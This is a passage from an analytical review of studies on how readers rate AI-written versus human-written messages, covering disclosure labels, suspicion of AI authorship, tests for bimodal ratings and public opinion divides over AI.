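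Order and length remain a problem in more recent comparisons. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues (2026) asked 224 people in Germany to rate two answers to a question from an online health forum. About 89% tended to rate ChatGPT's answer above the physiotherapist's. But everyone read the physiotherapist's answer first, and ChatGPT's was about five times as long (290 words against 55) and included specific exercises. Participants may have preferred ChatGPT's answer because it was fuller, not because of anything particular to AI writing. Gullison and Fu controlled length better, with a limit of five extra words. Schulz and colleagues did not measure attitudes to AI, so their results do not show whether people who like AI were more impressed.

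### Whether attitudes could work through suspicion

Gullison and Fu did not ask participants whether they had guessed that AI was involved. If some had, those who dislike AI could have marked down the versions they suspected, so attitudes could have affected the supposedly blind ratings. This would matter much only if a fair number of readers suspected AI without being told, and if their attitudes influenced how readily they became suspicious or how harshly they judged a text they suspected.

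Readers give lower ratings to texts they believe AI wrote. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), licensed mental health clinicians rated psychological advice without knowing whether it came from an expert or from AI. They guessed the source at roughly chance level, yet consistently gave higher ratings to the advice they believed an expert had written. An unfavourable view of AI may have lowered their ratings of the advice they attributed to it, but it is equally possible that they judged the quality first and then credited the better advice to an expert.

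A study of AI detection suggests that guesses about authorship depend partly on how good a text seems. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by the language model GPT-4o, and asked which was which. Participants tended to take the more readable text for the human one. Without feedback they were right 55.4% of the time, a little better than guessing. Those told after each answer whether they were right reached 65.1%.

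The researchers had asked participants beforehand how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, and found "no systematic correlation" between these attitudes and success at spotting AI text. One statement was significantly related to accuracy in the group with feedback and one in the group without it. Testing nine statements in two groups makes eighteen tests. If the tests were independent, two or more would be significant by chance about 23% of the time at the usual 5% threshold, so chance could explain both results. How often participants used AI made no difference to their accuracy either.

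This makes it unlikely that sceptics mark down AI text because they are better at recognising it. But they could still suspect AI more often without being more accurate, if they also wrongly suspect texts written by people. Milička and colleagues could not observe this, because their participants knew that exactly one text in each pair came from AI. Readers of a public health leaflet have no such prompt and may never consider that AI wrote it.

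In studies that checked, few readers of persuasive text suspected that AI had written it. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, gave Americans messages supporting a ban on assault weapons, then asked them to choose the most likely author from options that included an expert, a group of people, a child and an AI program. Only 5.6% of those who had read an AI-written message chose the AI program, compared with 5.3% of those who had read a human-written one. However, the researchers collected these answers in late 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's release, when few people had much experience of AI writing.

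### The Michigan experiments

*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) reports two more recent experiments at the University of Michigan. In the first, conducted in November 2024, 647 Americans were asked to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you note, a nanny application, a cover letter for a data analyst job or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all four, with light editing by the researchers. One group of participants was told nothing about authorship. The others read a short description of AI chatbots and were then told that Alex had written the message alone, that AI had generated all of it, or that either was possible. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence.

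Zhu and Molnar combined the ten ratings into a standardised score, where zero is the average across all participants and one unit is roughly one standard deviation.

| What participants learned about authorship | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote the message | 0.39 |
| Either was possible | 0.13 |
| AI generated the message | −0.94 |

Participants who learned nothing about authorship thought as well of Alex as those who believed that Alex had written every word. The researchers also used the scores to estimate how strongly the uncertain group suspected AI. They assumed that someone who is unsure averages the impressions they would form if certain of a human or an AI author, weighted by how probable each seems. The uncertain group's score was 0.26 below that of the human group, while the full penalty for AI authorship was 1.33. The ratio implies that the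 uncertain group saw about a 19% probability of AI authorship. This estimate was lowest for the cover letter (14%) and highest for the nanny's application (24%), although both applicants had an obvious motive to make their messages more persuasive.

When nobody mentions AI, the same formula gives an implied suspicion of about zero. Even at the edge of the margin of error for the difference between the human and no-information groups, it gives only about 6%, a figure Zhu and Molnar do not calculate. That 6% is close to the share who chose the AI program in the assault-weapons study, though the two studies were two years apart. The formula may underestimate suspicion, because people who are unsure may give a sender the benefit of the doubt to avoid a false accusation.

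The participants knew that people commonly use AI to write messages, but apparently did not think of it when they read Alex's email. Nearly half (46%) had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone else in the previous two weeks, and on average they estimated that 42% of Americans had done so at some time. Their self-rated AI expertise did not correlate significantly with their impressions.

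Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that the researchers repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 new participants and found the same pattern. They replaced Alex's emails with a social media post about an internship, text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner and a dating profile. Molnar, writing about both experiments in The Conversation, notes that people who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious of messages with undisclosed authorship than people who rarely or never used it. When the researchers disclosed AI authorship, these frequent users penalised the sender slightly less.

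That difference fits the idea that opinions of AI matter mainly when readers know AI is involved. But people's use of AI is an imperfect measure of their attitude toward it. The participants also judged the sender rather than how convincing the message was, and they responded to imagined situations. Someone may think less of a friend for sending an AI-written apology without finding a health agency's AI-written argument less convincing.

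### When readers do think of AI

In some settings, readers suspect AI authorship without seeing a label. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) used a language model to score 863 Amazon reviews that gave bestselling books three stars or fewer. Only 4.4% of the reviews raised AI authorship, but the share was 35.1% (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI, compared with less than 6% in each of the other seven categories. The subject may have prompted the suspicion, or these books may have contained more AI-written text. Reviewers who suspected AI also complained more than other critics about shallow content, and some seem to have used "AI-generated" to mean that the writing was generic. Because the study selected critical reviews, the percentages do not measure how common suspicion was among all readers. They do suggest that a vaccine message would arouse less suspicion than a book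 on how to use ChatGPT, unless something else about the message seemed artificial.

Experienced readers may also notice AI text more often when they are looking for it. Dibia cites research in which people who used language models daily for writing identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy. This is compatible with the Michigan results, because being able to recognise AI text helps little if a reader never considers whether AI wrote it. But it suggests that habitual chatbot users in a study advertised as being about AI would be more likely to recognise AI-written messages without being told than the participants in Gullison and Fu's vaccine survey were.

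*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that readers' opinions of AI can affect their ratings much more when AI is named as the author. Each of the 254 American participants read one of two very short stories, both written by the language model Claude, with a line naming Claude as the author, a line naming a human writer, or no author line. The labels had no reliable effect on average ratings. But for each standard deviation by which participants were more positive about AI, their willingness to recommend the story rose by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale when Claude was named and by 0.39 when a human was named, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006).

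The smaller figure may be the better guide to blind ratings, because readers who see no label seem to assume a human wrote the story. They typically estimated that it had taken 75 minutes to write, compared with 148 minutes among readers told the author was human and 6 among those told it was AI. The rise of 0.39 could occur because people who like AI also like Claude's prose, or because they rate everything higher. Fiction also differs from persuasion because readers have no argument to accept or reject. Todasco and Cesare did not report how strongly opinions of AI predicted recommendations of the unlabelled stories, so their results cannot be compared directly with the correlation of 0.064 in the vaccine study.

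## Two-peaked ratings and divided opinion

Participants in the vaccine study showed almost no average preference for the ChatGPT versions, yet the reported scores peaked near −4 and 4. The published figures make it unlikely that the sample contained one group that liked ChatGPT's style and another that disliked it, although the paper does not include the calculations that show why. Gullison and Fu, however, take the peaks to mean that respondents rated the ChatGPT versions either very highly or very poorly, which could indicate such a split, and they mention polarised responses as a possible cause.

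### What the peaks describe

In the paper's text, the peaks appear in the distribution of respondents' mean scores, each the average of one person's six ratings. The chart's caption describes "responses" as typically bimodal, which could refer to single ratings. In a chart of single ratings, a participant who strongly preferred ChatGPT's version of one message and the original of another would add to both peaks without consistently favoring either source.

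Two peaks in the single ratings would be unsurprising. Participants had to prefer one version of each message by 1 to 5 points, so no rating could be zero and the chart had to have a gap in the middle. This gap is too narrow to explain peaks as far out as 4, but peaks could appear there if most people answered 4 whichever version they chose and their choices split about evenly. Because the researchers counted choices of the original as negative, those answers would form two peaks, at −4 and 4.

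Averages have no such gap, since three ratings of 4 and three of −4 average to zero. We can calculate how widely the averages were spread from the paper's t-test, because t is the mean divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. With a mean of 0.107, a t of 0.734 and 138 people, the standard deviation must have been about 1.7. If nearly everyone had averaged close to −4 or 4, the standard deviation would have been about 4. The reported p-value of 0.4642 confirms that the test used 138 averages, because the same t calculated from all 828 single ratings would have given 0.4632.

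These figures also limit how many people could have had extreme averages. The squares of the 138 averages must add up to about 407, and an average of 4 or −4 adds 16 to that total. At most 25 people (18%) could therefore have averaged 4 or more in either direction. If 25 did, the other 113 would need averages very close to zero, so the tallest peak would be in the middle.

A simple model shows what the averages might have looked like without any camps. If every rating was either 4 or −4, decided by a coin toss, the expected results for 138 people would be:

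| Average of six ratings | Expected number of people |
|---|---|
| −4 or 4 | 4 |
| −2.67 or 2.67 | 26 |
| −1.33 or 1.33 | 65 |
| 0 | 43 |

In this model, single ratings have two peaks, but the averages have only one, at zero. The standard deviation of the averages is 1.63, close to the study's 1.72. Real participants did not choose at random as the model assumes, and their ratings varied in strength. If ratings were typically 3.5 points from zero instead of 4, the study's standard deviation would imply a correlation of about 0.09 between any two ratings by the same person. That would be a weak personal leaning, and habits such as always choosing the first message could explain some of it.

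Opinions of ChatGPT cannot explain the negative peak either. Only eight participants said that knowing about its role would lower their opinion of a message, and nearly all the others said it would improve their opinion. An average score near zero suggests that roughly 400 of the 828 ratings favoured the originals. The eight participants gave only 48 ratings in total, so most of the ratings favouring the originals must have come from people who said that ChatGPT's involvement would improve their opinion of a message.

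### Testing for two peaks

Researchers can test for two peaks instead of judging a chart by eye, though Gullison and Fu report no such test. One common measure, the bimodality coefficient, uses the sample size *n*, the skewness *s* (how lopsided the distribution is) and the excess kurtosis *k* (how heavy its tails are compared with a bell curve):

BC = (*s*² + 1) / (*k* + 3(*n* − 1)² / ((*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)))

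A flat distribution, in which every value is equally common, has a coefficient of 5/9, or about 0.555. Higher values suggest two peaks and lower values suggest one. In a large sample, the coin-toss model gives a coefficient of 1 for single ratings and 0.375 for people's averages, so whether the data appear to have two peaks depends on which set a researcher tests.

The coefficient can wrongly indicate two peaks when data are lopsided. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) demonstrated this in *Good things peak in pairs* with four constructed sets of 100 values. One set had a single peak and a long tail, but its coefficient was above 0.555 and higher than that of a similar set with two visible peaks. The answers about ChatGPT, mostly positive with a few negative, could produce the same error. The coefficient also has no known probability distribution, so researchers cannot calculate a proper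 p-value for it.

The dip test checks whether a distribution has more than one peak. It uses a curve showing the share of people who scored at or below each value. If the distribution has one peak, this curve steepens up to the peak and flattens after it. *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) defines the dip as the largest gap between the observed curve and the closest curve of that shape. A researcher then checks whether the dip is larger than chance would produce in samples from a flat distribution. Whole-number ratings make the curve rise in steps, which can enlarge the dip even when there is only one peak, so the test suits each respondent's average across several ratings better than single ratings.

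Pfister and colleagues recommend using both measures and being most confident when the two agree. Neither measure can show why a distribution has two peaks. In the vaccine study, the missing zero is one possible explanation.

### Polarisation and ambivalence

In a polarised public, different people hold opposing views, while an ambivalent person holds favourable and unfavourable views at the same time. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that many respondents endorsed both hopeful and fearful statements about AI, and interprets this as a sign that attitudes have several dimensions and are not polarised. On a single scale from negative to positive, someone with strong feelings both ways may choose the midpoint, as may someone who doesn't care. Separate positive and negative scores, like those of the GAAIS, can distinguish these two groups.

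An average can also hide opposite reactions in two groups. In the two invented studies below, two fans of AI and two sceptics each rate four pairs of messages. A positive rating means the person preferred the AI version.

| Reader | Study A: ratings | Average | Study B: ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4, −4, 4, −4 | 0 |
| Fan 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | −4, 4, −4, 4 | 0 |
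| Sceptic 1 | −4, −4, −4, −4 | −4 | 4, 4, −4, −4 | 0 |
| Sceptic 2 | −4, −4, −4, −4 | −4 | −4, −4, 4, 4 | 0 |

Both studies have an overall average of zero and eight ratings at each extreme, so charts of their individual ratings would be identical. A reader's attitude to AI predicts the ratings only in study A. The vaccine study looks much more like study B, because its averages are narrowly spread and have a correlation of 0.064 with views of ChatGPT.

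A label could still produce something closer to study A, and one way to check is to compare the spread of ratings with and without the label. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) collected 407 short essays and stories, some written with ChatGPT's help, and had 786 people rate them from one to five stars. They told a random half of the raters how each text had been written. When ChatGPT had drafted an argumentative essay, telling readers so lowered its average rating and made them disagree more about the same essay (p = 0.004 for the increase in variance). The spread would not have changed if everyone had lowered their ratings by the same amount.

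The wider spread suggests that readers reacted differently to the disclosure, but it does not establish that they split into two groups. The spread would also widen if reactions ranged gradually from mild to severe, and ratings have more room to vary when their average is further below the five-star maximum. Familiarity with ChatGPT did not divide readers consistently either. For essays it had drafted, the drop came mainly from people less familiar with it, who lowered their ratings by 0.39 stars, while for stories it had only edited, the drop came mainly from people who knew it better.

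### Whether the public forms camps over AI

Latent class analysis is a statistical method that sorts people into groups by their patterns of answers. Researchers fit models with different numbers of groups and choose one that describes the data well without using too many groups. The method can produce several groups even when opinions vary smoothly, so finding three types of respondent does not prove that the public has split into three distinct groups.

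Researchers seldom find two opposing groups. In a Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) identified an optimistic class (about 47% of respondents), an ambivalent one (42%) and a sceptical one (11%). The ambivalent respondents were hardly neutral, since 70% of them expected mass unemployment and 65% expected an uncontrollable superintelligence. The sceptical class doubted that AI would have much impact, or was indifferent to the question, which is different from disliking AI. *The artificial intelligence divide* (Wang, Boerman and colleagues, 2025) sorted 1,088 Dutch people into five groups by their attitudes, knowledge and skills. Two of the groups were sceptical, one expert and one unskilled. They might respond differently to the same AI-written leaflet, but an attitude scale alone would not separate them.

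Studies that group people by their answers to questions about AI are partly circular, because the groups will necessarily differ in their views of AI. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) avoided this by leaving views of AI out of the grouping. They sorted 40,960 World Values Survey respondents from 24 countries into eleven profiles by social position and by values on matters such as religion, family and authority. They then compared the profiles' answers to the question of whether AI is good or bad for humanity.

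Among people who gave one of those two answers, the share calling AI good ranged from 49.1% among "religious social traditionalists" to 62.2% among "secular private-choice individualists". Other religious profiles were above 60%, while the highly secular "cosmopolitan choice liberals" were at 54.1%. A person's profile accounted for only 0.70% of the variation in individual answers. Flanders and Nungsari conclude that "No profile is an AI camp". When they rebuilt the profiles with equal numbers from each country, many people changed groups, but the share of variation explained by profile rose only to about 1%.

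Values were still related to opinions of AI. A statistical model using the survey's other questions could distinguish a person who called AI good from one who called it bad about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The strongest predictor was whether people thought science and technology make the world better. This belief separated favourable from unfavourable respondents within nine of the eleven profiles, so people with similar values and social backgrounds often disagreed about AI. However, the question offered only "good" and "bad" as opinions, so the survey could not measure how many people were ambivalent.

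Latin American data lead to a similar conclusion. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) sorted respondents into four classes by demographics, economic outlook, politics and trust in institutions, without using the question about fear of AI. In 2023, between 15% and 17% of each class strongly agreed with the statement expressing this fear. Some differences between classes were statistically significant, but they were far too small to indicate opposing camps.

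### Partisan divisions

American party politics offers better evidence of a developing division, though more over who should control AI than over the technology itself. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that the parties were equally concerned about AI but differed widely in how far they trusted the United States to regulate it. Their opinions of AI companies have also diverged. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

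Sources disagree on whether this amounts to polarisation. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study in which views of AI closely matched existing political preferences, and voters were already sorting themselves into opposing camps. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*, an undated poll, found a smaller partisan gap on AI than on most other issues. Favourable views exceeded unfavourable ones by 17 points among Republicans and 2 points among Democrats, but unfavourable views led by 8 points among independents. If party loyalty were the main influence, independents would probably fall between the two parties.

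Partisan differences in AI use may have little to do with ideology. *The Politics of AI* reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The gap became statistically insignificant after the researchers accounted for education, and reversed when they also accounted for occupation and industry. Outside the US, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that political ideology did not shape support for regulating AI in seven countries. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about it.

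An experimenter who uses party as a proxy for attitudes toward AI would therefore put many people in the wrong group. Party could also affect ratings of a political message directly, because partisans tend to prefer arguments from their own side regardless of who wrote them.

### Whether these groups react differently to content

Few studies have both sorted people into attitude groups and recorded their reactions to specific content. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) did both in *LLM or Human?*, asking 69 people with machine-learning expertise to rate research abstracts written by a person, written by AI or edited by AI. From participants' answers about AI, they identified 27 "disclosure advocates", 18 "pragmatic skeptics" and 24 "optimists". They say that these orientations explain differences in how people evaluated the abstracts, but they support this with participants' comments and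 do not compare the groups' ratings. Such a comparison would have been imprecise, because there were only 18 sceptics, split between people who knew how the abstracts were written and people who had to guess. Even the sceptics agreed on average that AI has a role in research.

In *Societal Attitudes Toward Service Robots* (2024), people's attitude profiles predicted their discomfort and anxiety after an encounter with a robot, as well as their satisfaction with the service. But customers can see they are dealing with a robot, whereas readers of an unlabelled leaflet may not know that AI was involved.

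The closest evidence about political communication comes from Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), who treat attitudes as a matter of degree. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, they surveyed 1,850 Germans about organised public discussions of policy. Each participant read descriptions of six tasks, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, with AI performing three and humans the other three. Willingness to take part was 0.30 points lower when AI performed the task. This difference was larger among people who saw more risks in AI and smaller among those who saw more benefits.

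The paper does not calculate how much the penalty varies with attitudes, but its published coefficients allow an estimate. The penalty shrinks to about 0.03 points for someone one standard deviation above average in perceived benefits and one below in perceived risks, and grows to about 0.57 for someone with the opposite views. Both figures assume the person is average in other respects, including experience with AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call the result a new "deliberative divide", but their model estimates a gradual change in the penalty as attitudes change, with no boundary between two groups.

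Opinions about AI changed the penalty, but opinions about the benefits and risks of technology in daily life did not. This fits the principle of compatibility, since the questions about AI were closer to what participants were judging. But participants only read about what AI would do in the discussions and never saw a summary or argument it had written.

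## Health messages labelled as written by AI

In several health communication experiments, researchers showed people a complete message labelled as written by AI. The label usually lowered ratings a little. Only one of these experiments, on anti-vaping messages, used a standard attitude scale to test whether people hostile to AI reacted more strongly to the label, and they did not.

### GPT-3 against the CDC

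An early experiment, *Working with AI to persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, to write messages recommending COVID-19 vaccination. Much of the output was inaccurate or off topic. Prompts that included two sample messages worked best, but only 16 of the 52 messages they produced were usable without editing. The researchers chose ten good messages and compared them with ten messages, not screened for quality, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency.

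In a blind test, 852 people rated GPT-3's messages higher than the CDC's, but someone had first removed the model's failed messages. Beckmann, Link and Bachl (2025), in *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?*, gave ChatGPT no sample messages and picked its arguments for flu vaccination at random within each topic. Their 294 German participants, who also did not know the sources, rated medical experts' arguments higher.

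Karinshak and colleagues then added labels in a study of 1,496 participants, who each read one message written by either the CDC or GPT-3. Some participants saw no label, and the rest saw one crediting the message to the CDC, a doctor or AI, regardless of who had written it. All participants rated the strength of the argument from 1 to 5.

| Label | Message by the CDC | Message by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
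| None | 3.60 | 3.93 |
| CDC | 3.82 | 3.81 |
| Doctor | 3.70 | 3.79 |
| AI | 3.63 | 3.60 |

Without a label, GPT-3's messages were rated 0.33 points higher than the CDC's. The AI label removed this lead by lowering the rating of GPT-3's messages from 3.93 to 3.60, but it made almost no difference to the rating of the CDC's messages. This is odd, because readers had no way of knowing which labels were true.

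The oddity disappears when the AI label is compared with the CDC label instead of with no label. The CDC's messages scored 0.19 points lower when labelled as AI than when labelled as CDC, and GPT-3's scored 0.21 points lower. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports similar results for trust in health information, also on a five-point scale. Crediting a text to AI instead of to human professionals lowered trust by 0.25 points if a person had written it and by 0.20 if a language model had. An AI label therefore seems to lower scores by about a fifth of a point relative to a respected human source, whoever wrote the text. The size of its effect relative to no label is less certain.

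### Adjusting for trust

Karinshak and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted the source on the label. Trust averaged 3.98 out of 5 for doctors, 3.77 for the CDC and 3.10 for AI. When the researchers adjusted for trust, AI-labelled messages had the highest rating for argument strength, at 3.91, compared with 3.71 for the CDC label and 3.52 for the doctor label. They concluded that low trust in AI could explain why people rated AI-labelled messages lower.

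This is weak evidence, because people who saw the AI label rated their trust in AI, while people who saw the doctor label rated their trust in doctors. The adjustment estimates how each group would have rated the messages if its trust had been at the overall average of 3.6. Someone at that level in the AI group trusts AI more than most people do, while someone at that level in the doctor group trusts doctors less than most people do and may dislike vaccine messages from any source. Views on vaccination had a very large effect on ratings. In the blind test, vaccinated participants gave the CDC's arguments 4.07 and unvaccinated participants gave them 2.76. The adjustment in effect compares people with relatively high trust in AI to people with relatively low trust in doctors, and the first group could easily give higher ratings even if the label had no effect on anyone.

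The result also depends on an assumption about how trust and ratings are related. The published averages fit a rule in which each point of trust is worth about 0.6 points of argument strength, whichever source the person trusts. That may be reasonable for doctors and the CDC, since people who trust them tend to accept vaccines. Trust in AI may have much less to do with vaccines. If a point of trust in AI were worth only 0.2 points, the adjusted rating for AI-labelled messages would be about 3.7, roughly level with the CDC's. (These calculations do not appear in the paper.)

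Participants also rated their trust in AI after seeing the label, so the message could have influenced those ratings. A good message credited to AI might make a reader think better of AI. Because the researchers used trust only as a covariate, they did not test whether the AI label had a smaller negative effect among people who trust AI.

### Hostility to AI and anti-vaping messages

Lim and Schmälzle tested this kind of interaction in the second of two experiments. Both used fifteen anti-vaping messages generated by Bloom, an open language model, and fifteen tweets with hashtags such as #dontvape. Every participant rated all thirty. A randomly chosen half saw an accurate label before each message, either "AI-Generated Message" or "Human-Generated Tweet", and the other half saw no labels. The human label named no institution, so it lacked the authority of a doctor or the CDC.

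In the first experiment, 142 people aged 18 to 24 gave the AI messages an average of 4.31 out of 5 and the tweets 4.18 without labels. With labels, the averages were 4.23 and 4.21. The AI messages' lead shrank from 0.13 points to 0.02, a statistically significant change (p = 0.031), although neither rating changed significantly by itself. Labels made no significant difference when participants ranked the thirty messages from best to worst.

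This is weak evidence for an AI penalty. The researchers departed from their preregistered plan by recruiting from a second source and dropping one of the four rating questions. They explained both decisions, but a result this close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05 could have crossed it if they had chosen differently.

The 183 adults in the second experiment also completed the negative half of the GAAIS. Their hostility to AI averaged 3.04 on its five-point scale. The published model gives estimates for people with average hostility and for people one standard deviation below and above the average.

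| Hostility to AI | Labels' effect on AI messages | Labels' effect on human tweets | AI's lead without labels | AI's lead with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2.24) | +0.17 | +0.34 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Average (3.04) | +0.01 | +0.07 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| High (3.84) | −0.14 | −0.20 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Labels reduced the lead of AI messages over tweets by about 0.17 points among the people least hostile to AI, but increased it by about 0.05 among the most hostile. For each extra point of hostility, the labels' effect shifted by 0.14 points in AI's favour. The three-way interaction between label, author and attitude is negative (b = −0.14) because it measures tweets relative to AI messages.

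Negative attitudes toward AI moderated the effect of the labels, as Lim and Schmälzle report. The people who rated messages labelled as AI-written below those labelled as human-written were the ones with the least negative attitudes toward AI. The result could easily be misread as showing that sceptics penalised AI more.

Labels raised the ratings of both AI messages and tweets among the least hostile readers and lowered them among the most hostile, with larger effects for tweets. If the experiment had tested only AI messages, this pattern would have looked like prejudice against AI. Hostile readers may have disliked labels in general, or the pattern may be due to chance. Of the six label effects in the table, only the rise of 0.34 for tweets was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.042).

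The interaction is less certain than it first appeared. Lim and Schmälzle reported the same estimate (−0.14) in their 2023 preprint and 2024 journal article, but the p-value rose from 0.003 to 0.018. Both models allowed for some participants giving higher ratings overall than others. The article's model also allowed for participants differing in how much they preferred AI messages to tweets. People probably do differ in this way, so 0.018 is the safer figure.

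Lim and Schmälzle suggest that readers hostile to AI may have read the messages more closely and so paid more attention to their content than their source. But they did not measure attention, and these readers did not rate AI messages higher when they saw labels. The AI messages did better relative to the tweets only because the tweets' ratings fell more.

The timing of the attitude questions allows another explanation. Participants answered them after rating the messages, when half had already seen fifteen texts marked as AI-generated. Some who found these texts impressive may have become more worried about what AI can do. Hostility to AI would then be associated with admiration for the AI messages without having affected any rating. Lim and Schmälzle recommend that future studies measure attitudes in a way that does not alert participants to the purpose.

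### Unlabelled ratings and choices in the same experiment

In the group that saw no labels, AI's lead over the tweets shrank by about 0.10 points for each extra point of hostility toward AI (p = 0.013). People who were friendlier to AI preferred its messages more strongly, even without being told which ones they were. They may have liked AI's prose more or guessed correctly which messages were AI-written, but the researchers did not ask participants who they thought wrote the messages. Gullison and Fu found no clear link of this kind in their vaccine study.

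In the same group, each extra point of hostility toward AI went with a rating 0.25 points higher for the AI messages (p = 0.01), and with an even larger increase for the tweets. Disliking AI is unlikely to make people appreciate its writing, so this simple correlation could be misleading. One of the rating questions asked whether each message made the participant concerned about vaping, and people who worry easily could agree with that as well as with the GAAIS's negative statements.

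Participants also chose the best five of the thirty messages. According to the published model, someone with average hostility to AI chose about 2.6 AI messages without labels and 2.1 with them (p = 0.023 for the difference). Hostility did not significantly moderate the effect of labels (p = 0.73). The estimated loss was larger among the most hostile people (0.62 messages) than among the least hostile (0.42), as one would expect if sceptics penalised AI more, but the gap is small relative to the standard errors, which exceed 0.3 for each estimate.

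Participants' choices suggest a penalty for AI authorship that barely appears in their ratings. Among people with average hostility toward AI, labels changed the rating of AI messages by only 0.01 points, but AI messages took half a place fewer in the top five on average. Someone who would give two messages 4 out of 5 may still have to choose between them, and may use authorship to decide. Campaign staff face a similar choice when they pick a few messages from a long list. The experiment was small, and the ranking task in the first experiment showed no such effect, so the finding needs to be replicated.

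### Newer experiments

Four newer experiments have larger samples but contain less information about attitudes to AI. Beckmann and colleagues followed their blind survey with a labelling experiment. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (Chang, Cai and Zhao, 2025) tested long anti-smoking messages by ChatGPT on people who smoke. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) asked people to judge advice given to fictional patients. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026) used short ChatGPT texts about nutrition, which inform more than they persuade.

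| Experiment | Participants | Labels | Main effect of naming AI | Views or experience of AI recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beckmann and colleagues | 1,029 in Germany | Vaccination committee, ChatGPT, both, or none | Argument strength 0.40 lower than for the committee (5-point scale) | Trust in AI, openness to new AI technology |
| Chang and colleagues | 480 US smokers | Experts or AI | Source credibility 0.36 lower (7-point scale) | None |
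| Landrum and colleagues | 1,502 US adults | Human nurse, "AI nurse" or ChatGPT | Credibility of advice 0.32 to 0.40 lower (5-point scale) | Experience with AI |
| König and colleagues | 774 German adults | ChatGPT or none | No significant effect | Experience with AI, attitudes to its use for health information |

König and colleagues collected the attitude answers after telling every participant that ChatGPT had written the text, and they report those answers in a separate paper. So of the four studies, only the one by Beckmann and colleagues tested whether people's opinion of AI changed the effect of a label.

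### Trust in AI and trust in the alternative

Beckmann and colleagues used a single argument for flu vaccination, written by medical experts, that had scored well in the blind survey. They credited it to ChatGPT, to Germany's Standing Committee on Vaccination, or to the committee working with ChatGPT, or they gave no source. Participants rated the argument 0.22 points weaker under the ChatGPT label than with no label, and 0.40 points weaker than under the committee's name. Part of the gap between human and AI labels may therefore come from experts' names raising ratings, although the committee's lead over no label was not significant. The argument's rating was 0.25 points lower when the label said the committee had used ChatGPT than when it named the committee alone. A health agency that openly uses AI for its leaflets might lose some of the benefit of putting its name on them.

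Participants' trust in AI, measured with one question, did not significantly change the gap between the ChatGPT label and any other label in ratings of argument strength or correctness. Their openness to new AI technology made no significant difference either.

The two results are compatible, because Karinshak and colleagues never tested whether the label's effect varied with trust in AI. The researchers, however, say their result contradicts that study.

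The German result rules out only a strong effect of trust in AI on how people respond to the labels. Within its margin of error, the 0.40-point gap between the committee and ChatGPT could grow or shrink by up to about 0.2 points for each extra point of trust, so two people on either side of the average could still react quite differently. Few participants trusted AI (the average was 2.32 out of 5), and about half had never used AI tools such as ChatGPT. Gullison and Fu had the opposite problem, with too few sceptics to study.

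In this experiment, readers' opinion of the experts predicted the size of the AI penalty better than their opinion of AI did. For each extra point of trust in the vaccination committee, its lead over ChatGPT in argument strength grew by about 0.20 points, judging from the published margin of error. The lead also grew with trust in science. The principle of compatibility explains part of the difference between trust in the experts and trust in AI, since the researchers asked about the committee named on the label but about AI in general instead of ChatGPT. It cannot explain all of it, because trust in science is as broad as trust in AI.

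Landrum and colleagues measured medical scepticism in the United States with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". People who scored higher considered the AI nurse more competent (a correlation of 0.18). They did not consider the human nurse significantly less competent, but rated that nurse lower on benevolence, which included trustworthiness and lack of bias. People who distrust the medical profession may welcome a source that seems independent of it.

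However, medical scepticism had no significant correlation with the perceived competence of ChatGPT, which is less connected to the medical profession than an AI nurse trained on medical data. The analysis was exploratory and concerned opinions of the source rather than the advice. Still, it suggests that studies should ask participants about the human author on the label as well as about AI. Otherwise, a person who distrusts doctors may appear to support AI.

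Experience with AI was not a good substitute for attitude in these studies. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, more experienced people rated all three sources, including the human nurse, as more competent, and experience did not significantly change the gap between them. König and colleagues also found no significant moderation by experience for willingness to share the text. They recorded only whether people had ever used AI, so someone who had tried a chatbot once counted the same as a daily user.

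### Readers who miss the label

König and colleagues placed their label directly below the text: "Note: This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." When they later asked whether the text had named its author, only 41.5% of those who had seen the note said yes, and 135 of 383 people (35%) could say that the author was AI. People with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to identify the author as AI.

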